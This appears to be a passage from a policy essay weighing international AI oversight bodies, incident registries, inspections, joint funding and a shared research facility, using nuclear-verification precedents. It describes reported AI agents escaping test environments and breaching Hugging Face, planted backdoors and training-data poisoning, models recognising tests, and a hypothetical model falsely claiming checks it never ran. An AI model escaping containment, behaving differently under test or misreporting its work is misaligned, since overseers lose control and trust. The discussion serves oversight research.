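The thresholds would need the most technical work. The leaders did not specify any (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). A usable threshold might be that a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Governments would have to agree on the test network, the tools the model gets and the number of attempts, or they might meet only to argue about the test.

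According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked on 13 October for a body to oversee containment standards and keep an eventually public registry of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep frontier models physically separate from outside networks at first.

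Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has blamed the recent incidents mainly on engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they called some of the breaches an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practice. If LeCun is right, the case for inspection is arguably stronger, because inspectors already know how to look for bad engineering.

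Governments have since made progress on the technical pieces but not on the agency. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, as did Britain and France, which had stayed out of the September appeal. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository for testing tools and non-sensitive results, and rapid alerts about serious incidents. Developers promised to build ways of shutting their models down, including during training.

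The Paris signatories' only step toward a new body was to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that they set no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), though Britain plans to pursue AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers said they would explore sharing AI testing methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

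### How the IAEA does science

The IAEA opened in 1957 and is best known for its inspectors, but inspection depends on a good deal of laboratory work. At a plant that handles nuclear material, inspectors check whether the books balance:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 260 kg. It should have 540 kg left. If inspectors measure 537 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. With a standard uncertainty of 2 kg, measurement error could easily explain the difference. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so an uncertainty of 2 kg is tolerable but 20 kg would not be.

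Even here the method has limits. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so at such plants the agency also relies on cameras, seals and frequent checks.

The agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyse samples of uranium and plutonium. They also handle swipe samples, which can reveal activity that a state has not declared. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth. The laboratory then replaces the site's name with a code and sends parts of the sample to other laboratories in a network of more than 20, in about a dozen countries including the United States, Russia and China. The analysts look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium without knowing where the sample came from. A government that disputes the result therefore has to explain why laboratories in several countries found the same thing.

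The IAEA does not build most of its own instruments. About 20 countries run support programmes in which their national laboratories develop detectors, cameras and software to meet needs the agency sets out. This keeps the agency fairly small but leaves it dependent on the countries with the best laboratories.

Much of the agency's other science has nothing to do with weapons. In a coordinated research project, typically 10 to 15 institutes in different countries spend three to five years on one question, such as how to measure the radiation dose in a cancer treatment. Each institute does its share of the work at home, while the agency organises the meetings and pays modest sums, mostly to institutes in poorer countries. A separate technical cooperation programme supplies training and equipment to about 150 countries and territories, which gives countries with no nuclear industry a reason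 to support an organisation that would otherwise offer them little except inspections.

### Shared data and separate verdicts

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force, because the United States, China and several other states whose approval it needs have not ratified it. The organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty already collects data. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and most of them are working. Of the stations, 170 record vibrations in the ground, 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 detect sound underwater.

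A suspicious event passes through the system in roughly this way:

1. Stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna.
2. Computers compare the times at which a signal reached different stations and work out where it started. The first automatic list of events comes out within about two hours.
3. Analysts correct the list over the following days. They can often rule out an explosion from the pattern of the vibrations, since earthquakes tend to produce stronger waves along the surface.
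4. Member states can get both the analysts' bulletin and the raw readings.
5. Each state decides for itself whether the event was a nuclear test.

When North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, stations around the world recorded the shock. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization published no verdict, and governments drew their own conclusions.

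Rivals can accept this arrangement because they need to trust only the readings, which they can compare with their own, and not the Vienna staff's judgement. Small countries also get the same data as large ones. An AI agency could similarly send incident records to every member and let each national institute judge whether a model had escaped control or an engineer had left a port open. This might suit governments that want to keep their own approach. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews.

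The main difference is how the data arrives. Instruments thousands of kilometres away register an underground explosion, whether or not the state responsible wants anyone to know. When a model escapes from a test, the evidence is on the developer's computers and perhaps the victim's. A data centre for AI incidents would therefore have hardly any sensors of its own and would depend on people reporting what they found.

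### What an AI agency could do today

| Function | Nuclear counterpart | Is there a working method? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident registry | Sharing of data on suspected nuclear tests | Yes for collecting reports; no for finding unreported incidents |
| Reference tests | Samples whose content the agency knows | Yes for simple question-and-answer tests; only partly for agents |
| Containment checks | Seals and cameras | Yes for known security faults; no for faults nobody has found yet |
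| Verifying compute use | Balancing the books on plutonium | Yes for counting declared chips; not yet for showing what they did |
| Training evaluators | Technical cooperation | Yes, for the tests that already work |

#### An incident registry

A registry of escapes is the easiest place to start. Each record would have to show which model was involved, what tools and permissions it had, how the developer had contained it, what it did and who noticed. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* already offers a template with 29 criteria. It covers AI incidents of every sort, so the registry would need to add technical detail, above all logs of the agent's actions.

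The breach of Hugging Face shows why speed matters. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. If Hugging Face could have immediately alerted every developer to the addresses and methods the intruder used, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner.

Incident reports are hard to compare across developers. Suppose developer A reports six escapes and developer B reports two. If A's agents ran for 3 million hours and B's for 200,000, then A had 2 reported escapes per million hours and B had 10. B's reported rate is five times A's, but A may have missed more of its escapes or left more of them unreported. The number of reports is the product of four factors: hours of use, escapes per hour, the share of escapes the developer notices, and the share of those it reports. A registry that collects only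 the reports cannot separate these factors, so developers would also have to report hours of use, and inspectors would need to stage occasional escapes to test whether developers notice them.

Companies differ in how much they disclose about incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. The company had said it would "aim to share" relevant information with authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

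Publication could make companies less frank. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency run a reporting system for events at power reactors and restrict the detailed reports mainly to regulators and operators, so that people will describe their mistakes. A recent log of a successful escape could also help an attacker, though after two years it would probably help mostly researchers. The October scientists' idea of a registry that becomes public later seems a reasonable compromise.

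#### Reference tests and containment

The IAEA checks laboratories by sending them samples whose content it already knows. An AI agency could do the same with open models. Its staff might secretly train a model to give away a password whenever a user mentions a certain town, then send copies to 15 national institutes and see which ones found the flaw. That would show whose methods work, which comparing scores can't do when nobody knows the true answer. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so a good result would be only weak evidence that an institute could find accidental flaws.

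Inspectors can already check containment, at least in part, by tracing cables, reading the list of people with access and checking whether the logs are complete. But Nolan reports that OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, which would not have been on a list of known faults. Full separation from the internet would have closed that route, but isolated machines can still be breached. The Stuxnet computer worm reached some at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably on a USB drive. Isolation also makes some tests less realistic, because an agent that normally works online has to use an imitation of the internet.

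#### Verifying the use of compute

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles plutonium, because they are physical objects, few factories make the best ones, and an inspector can count them. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full capacity, the centre could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. An inspector would need only a reliable chip count and the dates to show that the centre could not have broken the limit in that time, whatever its owner did.

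A developer with 100,000 of the same chips running at 40% of their top speed could pass the limit in 29 days. The owner may say that the chips spent the month answering customers' questions. To check that claim, the inspector has to find out what the chips computed, preferably without seeing the company's model or its customers' data.

Researchers have proposed a spot check for declared training runs. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the training data for each stretch. The inspector picks a stretch at random, reruns it from its starting copy on trusted computers and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches and the inspector checks 60, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The method does not cover undeclared training runs. Small numerical differences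 between machines also mean that even an honest rerun may not match exactly.

Research could improve all of this. In 2024 a group of scientists that included Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed global funds for independent research on safety and verification, with money from governments, philanthropists and companies, according to Fortune (2024). Such funds could support an AI agency as the national support programmes support the IAEA. Verification would still have drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its own plan.

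#### Training evaluators

An agency could start teaching evaluators almost at once. Trainees could practise on open models and follow the Network's guidance on automated tests, then repeat a published test and compare their results with the original. The agency could not teach them a settled method for measuring how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because experts don't have one.

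### A laboratory or an inspectorate first

Some supporters of an agency see a CERN for AI as a distraction. Governments have limited money and attention, and few engineers who understand frontier models. A laboratory is also easier to agree on, since it doesn't require any company to change what it does. Ministers could open one, say they had dealt with AI safety, and postpone the rules.

This worry about politics is plausible but hard to test, and a laboratory and an inspectorate need not compete. In October 2023, for example, a group that included Bengio and Gary Marcus called for a treaty with global limits on compute, a CERN for AI safety and a compliance commission like the IAEA, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). The worry applies more strongly to a laboratory that costs €10 billion a year than to one that borrows a computing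 cluster.

Supporters of a laboratory can reply that an inspectorate cannot inspect models reliably until the measurement science is settled. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the best available test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The test flags 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, so more than half of the flagged models are safe. The other 2 dangerous models pass and receive an international certificate. An agency that published such results would quickly lose developers' trust, perhaps justifiably.

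The IAEA had a much better start than an AI safety body would. When it was founded in 1957, chemists had been measuring uranium and plutonium for well over a decade, and a kilogram of either meant the same thing in every country. An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen because less of it remains, but it would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, since a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

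However, the IAEA began inspections before its science was complete. Its inspectors checked the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then tested swipe sampling and began using it regularly in 1996. It learned what it needed to measure partly from this failure, and a laboratory with no inspectors would probably have taken longer to discover the problem.

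So the reply is right about certifying models as safe, but an inspectorate could still begin by checking facts about machines and records, such as whether the test computer had a route to the internet, whether the logs are complete, and whether the developer ran the tests it promised. An agency could do this now and leave judgements about a model's intentions until someone has a reliable test for them.

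In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the German civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could hold developers liable under existing law. He is probably right that a full inspectorate would take years. The United States proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made inspection a general duty for states without nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. A duty to report can take effect much sooner. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that was in force by October.

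The nuclear precedent is weakest on inspecting the leading powers, which is where an AI agency would need it most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections, although they have volunteered some of their civilian sites. An AI agency's most important inspections would be in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and neither has signed the September appeal or the Paris declaration. The American government can also restrict what American companies share. CNA reports that until 11 October it was blocking them from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models. An incident registry could get further than an inspectorate without the American government's support, because three of the large American developers have already promised in Paris to share information about serious incidents.

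## The case against creating a new research body

Someone can value AI safety research without wanting a new international organisation to do it. Frontier AI companies, universities and national AI institutes already employ safety researchers. A new body would have to recruit from these places and ask those companies for access to their models. Ho and colleagues, who set out the idea of an international AI Safety Project, concede that it might struggle to get enough access and that drawing safety researchers away from frontier developers may not be worthwhile.

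### Working beside the model

Suppose a model in training starts telling users that it has run checks it never ran. A safety researcher at the developer can use the weekly saved copies of the weights to find when the false reports began, and see which training tasks the engineers added that week. She can then retrain the model from an earlier copy without those tasks and see whether the problem recurs. An outsider who gets the finished model months later can show that it makes false reports, but will find it much harder to show why. The outsider can also only recommend a remedy, because the developer decides what goes into its next model.

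OpenAI has made a version of this argument, saying that frontier developers are uniquely positioned to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But OpenAI also called outside research essential, partly because some of it would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. A mathematician trying to prove that a weak AI system can reliably check a stronger one's work has little need to work where AI models are trained.

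Being close to the model doesn't give developers skills they lack. Yann LeCun thinks many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. If he is right, some of the best people to study containment are outside those companies.

The proximity argument is strong for research on how training produces a behaviour, but much weaker for theory and security. It is also more about where researchers work than who pays them, so an international body could post its own staff at a developer if the developer agreed.

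### Where a scarce researcher does most good

Few people can do the hands-on work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations. If a new body hires ten of their best people, those organisations must replace them with less experienced staff or leave the jobs empty.

Whether that is a loss depends on how many developers use the results. Suppose there are five developers, and a researcher at one of them gets ten useful results a year. Her employer uses all ten but publishes only three, so the other four developers use three each, for a total of 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 uses. At an international body, poorer access to models cuts her output to six results, but the body publishes all of them, which makes 5 × 6 = 30 uses, so she does more good by moving.

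If her employer published seven of the ten results, the total would be 10 + 4 × 7 = 38, and she should stay. The break-even point is five published results. This assumes that developers use everything they can read, which favors the new body. The talent argument therefore gets weaker the more results companies withhold. They seem to withhold a lot, at least in evaluation. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, told NPR that transparency is currently "quite poor overall".

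The usual reply to the talent argument is to propose joint appointments, in which a researcher keeps her company job and spends perhaps two days a week at the international body. Joint appointments are common in AI. LeCun ran Facebook's AI research for years while he was a professor at New York University, and Zico Kolter heads a department at Carnegie Mellon University while serving on OpenAI's board.

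Joint appointments make independence harder to maintain. A joint appointee may know why her employer's model misbehaves but be unable to tell her colleagues at the international body. Even if she can tell them, others may doubt her judgement of that model or of a competitor's. Joint appointments therefore suit work on general methods better than assessments of particular models. A body that insisted on people with no industry ties might not find enough of them. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

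A body could also recruit people who don't work on AI safety yet. When the UK AI Security Institute offered grants for AI safety research in 2025, it received more than 800 applications and funded about 60. Many of the rejected applicants may not have been good enough, and being able to write a proposal doesn't mean being able to run a large experiment. Still, experienced evaluators seem to be scarcer than researchers in general.

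### Several teams or one plan

Nobody knows which approach to safe AI will work, which is a reason to try several. If five teams pursue different approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single organisation that put all the money into the most promising approach would do better only if it raised that approach's chance of success from 10% to more than 41%.

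But separate teams are often less independent than they look, because they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. Suppose all five approaches depend on one shared assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, they all fail, and if it is true, each has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each team still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 34%.

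A coordinator could improve on this by deliberately funding an approach that rests on a different assumption. Although coordination does harm when it makes everyone follow one plan, it helps when it stops everyone from relying on the same assumption. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that Mia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, used the argument for independent teams to explain why her company was contributing to a common fund. That argument counts against a single laboratory with one research programme, but not against shared funding.

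### What existing organisations already do

Existing organisations already do technical work that a new body might repeat. In 2024, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts. The standards organisations ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

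| Organisation | Technical work | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD with the Global Partnership on AI | Tracks AI incidents in news reports, compares AI with human abilities, publishes developers' accounts of how they manage risk | Does not test frontier models |
| ISO/IEC | Standards on terms, risk management, and ways to assess whether neural networks are robust | A standard often takes about three years |
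| ITU | Standards for tracing AI-generated media; work with the World Health Organization on benchmarks for medical AI | Does little on severe risks from frontier models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Shares information about threats and vulnerabilities among members, publishes reports on testing, supports a research fund of over $10 million | Its members are the companies whose models need study |

The duplication argument is convincing against a new body that would mainly write standards or collect incident reports. The OECD, for example, could add a restricted section to its existing work for reports of AI systems escaping test environments. Chinese and American experts already sit on the ISO/IEC committee, and a new organisation might take years to bring them together.

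The argument against a new laboratory is weaker, because none of the four runs experiments on frontier models. A laboratory would overlap more with national institutes, which already do research as well as testing. For instance, the agreements that the American institute made with three developers in May 2026 cover "targeted research" as well as tests before release, according to NIST. An existing organisation would need new engineers and computers for this work, as a new laboratory would, so using one would save on diplomacy and administration but not on most of the cost.

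### Opposition to a regulator and opposition to research

The US government is the most powerful opponent of new international AI institutions, and its officials mostly object to global control of AI. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House's science office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintains an atmosphere of fear. In September he told the UN Security Council that a global regulator would not secure prosperity, but that the United States supports international dialogue, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

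Other officials have left more room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) adds that officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity threats and deepfakes.

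The administration has also supported some shared research. In September 2025, the American and British governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology. They said they intended to run joint research programmes, and that their national AI institutes would work together on measurement and exchange staff. The memorandum is not binding and commits no money. The United States has also stayed in the Network of national institutes.

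These arrangements involve a few partners that the United States chose, and none of them creates a body that could outvote it. They suggest that the administration might accept a modest research project with allies, but they are much weaker evidence that it would join a UN laboratory, even one with no power to regulate.

#### The White House accord

The Trump administration's alternative to regulation is to have companies check themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

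The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced the dates on 3 December.

| Layer of control | What the companies agreed to, and by when |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls on what models can do and which systems they enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
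| Internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the company's board | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

No treaty negotiation could have set deadlines this close, which is an advantage of leaving the work with companies. But an auditor hired in December can use only the tests that exist by then. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. The companies also agreed to meet and develop standards together, and they might pay for better tests, but they would then be choosing the tests for their own audits.

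#### European officials and LeCun

European officials argue instead that the necessary rules already exist. In August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, called loss of human control over AI one of the most serious security risks. She pointed to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to assess risks continuously, but also stressed the need for international cooperation (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, went further and called the rules "fully fit for purpose".

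Several EU lawmakers doubt this, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission's AI Office has about 125 staff, and the EU needed months to get one of Anthropic's models for testing after American export-control orders. In any case, a law that requires developers to assess the risk of losing control does not give them a reliable way to assess it, so someone who agrees with Regnier about the rules could still want more shared research.

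LeCun's objection applies more directly to research. He told Forlini that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that OpenAI's agents had done what they were asked in badly designed test environments. On this view, a company that wants to prevent the next breach should hire good security engineers, and a new laboratory would study a problem that engineers know how to solve.

That is a good argument against using the breaches alone to justify a laboratory. But even a well-built test environment with better isolation doesn't show what a model will do once customers are using it, because the model may recognise the test.

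LeCun also worries that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from newcomers, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. That is a reason to be wary of licensing, but a laboratory that published its safety methods would, if anything, help newcomers, who can least afford to develop their own.

### Joint funding through the Alignment Project

Governments can pay for research together without employing the researchers. The main example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. A week earlier, the White House had called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

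By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The partners include the Canadian and Australian national institutes, British research agencies, philanthropists, and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and told Business Today that its contribution does not influence which projects win funding.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and average roughly £450,000, with £27 million for about 60 projects. Researchers can also get credits for cloud computing and model queries, and advice from the institute's scientists. At the launch, DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available. That would pay for many small experiments, but not for repeatedly training a large model.

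The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose among applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries:

1. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101.
2. Shortlisted applicants worked with the institute to improve their plans and budgets.
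3. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60.

The winners include three projects so different that one laboratory director would have been unlikely to choose them all. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can follow. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which could make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

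It is too early to judge the research, because the institute only announced the grants in February 2026, but the funding already looks uncertain. The British government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but according to a later update on the project's website, a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

The field is also small enough that a funder's advisers and grantees can overlap. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly, and his non-profit received a grant. That doesn't mean he had any say in the award, but a permanent fund would need clear rules for such cases.

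#### A fund that has lasted

The Human Frontier Science Program is an example of much steadier joint funding. Japan proposed it to the other G7 countries in 1987, and it has paid for basic research in the life sciences since about 1990. Member governments contribute to a common budget, recently about $50–60 million a year.

Its main grants go to teams of two to four researchers in different countries, who typically share $300,000 to $500,000 a year for three years. Applicants first send a short outline. A scientific committee then invites those with the best outlines to write full proposals, so most researchers don't spend weeks on a bid that will fail. Only the lead applicant has to work in a member country. More than two dozen of the scientists it has funded have won Nobel Prizes, although some would surely have won without its funding.

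The programme has no laboratory, but it has a small secretariat in Strasbourg and a board of member governments. A joint fund that lasts for decades will probably become a small institution too. That shouldn't trouble most opponents of a new research body, because the researchers stay at their current institutions and the fund can drop an approach by not renewing a grant.

### What grants leave undone

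Unlike a biologist, who can usually grow her own cells, an AI safety researcher often depends on a developer for the model she wants to study. A grant can pay her to work outside the company, but it doesn't give her the model's logs or weights. Joint funding therefore does little to enable research that companies have reasons not to publish, such as a study showing that a safeguard in a popular product fails, or a comparison of how often rival models deceive their users.

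Some neglected research needs only money. A university team could develop verification tools using its own chips and an open model, so a joint fund could usefully set aside part of its budget for this work.

Countries without a national AI institute are also poorly served. Researchers from 42 countries applied to the Alignment Project, but the 60 winning projects came from only eight, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A fund that judges proposals only on quality will tend to favour places that already have strong teams. It could support international teams, as the Human Frontier Science Program does, and reserve some grants for teams with a partner in a country that has no institute.

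This would train people, but a government also needs someone to call when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, and a three-year research grant doesn't pay for that. A few neighbouring countries could share a small permanent team, perhaps hosted by a university, without creating a new global body. They would need funding that continues after the grants end.

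## Does safety research need one shared facility?

Researchers with grants still need computers to run their experiments on. Supporters of a central facility argue that some important safety experiments are too large for anyone outside the big companies, or would go much better if the researchers worked in one place. Opponents think that most useful work is small enough for a university, and that a new facility would open too late to matter. Both could be right about different experiments. A facility is justified only if there is important work that existing groups can't do, or would do much worse, and if governments can build the facility in time.

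### What four kinds of experiment cost

The cost of safety experiments varies enormously. The chip costs below assume a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $3 an hour.

| Kind of work | Example | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running an evaluation | 21,730 attempts at tasks by AI agents, covering nine models and nine tests | $40,000 |
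| Studying the internals of an open-weight model | A public toolkit for the Gemma 2 models, which took about 6 × 10²² operations | $125,000 in chip time |
| Testing a training method on a small model | Half an hour on one chip | $1.50 per trial |
| Repeating an experiment at frontier scale | Training GPT-4 from scratch | $40 million for chips and energy |

The evaluation in the table is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a team led by Princeton researchers published in 2025. Attempts cost less than $2 each on average, and a tester can run them from anywhere with an internet connection. Some evaluations cost much more, such as a trial in which amateurs attempt laboratory work with a model's help. But most of the money pays for people and laboratory space, so a shared computing centre wouldn't make the trial much cheaper.

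Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope toolkit in 2024. It contains more than 400 small networks called sparse autoencoders, each of which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate signals that researchers can try to interpret. Training them took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models they are used to study. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of internal activity, and storing that for a few months could cost more than the chips. But because Google DeepMind gave the results away, a student can build on them with a single chip.

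The Centre for Future Generations argues that further progress on model internals seems to need a lot of compute, which would make the field a good fit for a CERN for AI. That is plausible for the largest models. If the 15% ratio also held for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the same treatment would cost about $31 million, nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project has raised. But someone would need to do this only once per model and could then share the results.

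### Ten failures in small models

The cheapest entry in the table is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It had AI agents act as safety researchers and try to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the new model, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved on the untrained model's results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

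The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, which took 75 chip-hours and cost $225. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960. The total is under $1,200 per failure and $12,000 for all ten, excluding the computing for the scoring and the salaries of the people who built the tests. Agents can cost more. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports a bill of $18,000 for 800 hours, or about $22 an hour. Even at that price, a university department could afford to repeat the work on the ten failures.

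These results weaken the argument that a facility is needed to bring together people with scarce skills. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, if agents can do a good share of the routine experiments, a laboratory gains less from hiring another fifty engineers and more from good tests and enough chips.

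The study also offers a little evidence that working together helps. When the AI agents working on flattery could no longer read each other's findings, their improvement fell from 23.3% of the possible gain to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the result may not apply to human scientists. But the agents benefited from a shared record of results, which scientists can have without sharing a building.

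The study offers much less evidence about the largest models. The agents reduced the ten failures in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That set had only about 2,400 examples. Outsiders could write that many, but only Anthropic had access to the early version.

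Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further heavy training on other tasks, which frontier models usually get. They also warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each trial take far longer. For example, a trial that needs 500 chips for three days would cost $108,000. If an agent thinks of 150 methods in two days, testing them all on a single failure would cost $16 million, so the agent is not much help unless someone can pay for the trials.

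### Experiments that have to be large

Some questions are about training itself, so researchers can't answer them by adjusting a finished model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added poisoned documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Whatever the model's size, about 250 documents were enough to make it produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. To learn whether 250 would be enough for a frontier model, someone has to train one on poisoned data.

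Training the largest of those models once takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or $42,000 of chip time. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $208 million, and a careful team would want more than one. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose researchers made the GPT-4 estimate in the table, expected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. No university or national institute could easily pay for runs this large, so the argument for pooling money is strong here.

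This example is weaker as an argument for a new facility, because a developer could run the same experiment at little extra cost by planting a harmless phrase in a model it already planned to train. Governments would need the developer's cooperation and would have to trust its account of the result. A shared facility would be most useful for large experiments that developers refuse to run or can't credibly run on themselves. There may not be many of those, and nobody has published a good list.

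### What €30–35 billion would buy

The European plan for a CERN for AI is far bigger than such experiments require. Its budget comes from the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 report, which assumed 2024 prices and three years of operation.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | Markups of 28% within racks and 15% between them | €5 billion |
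| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5 billion |
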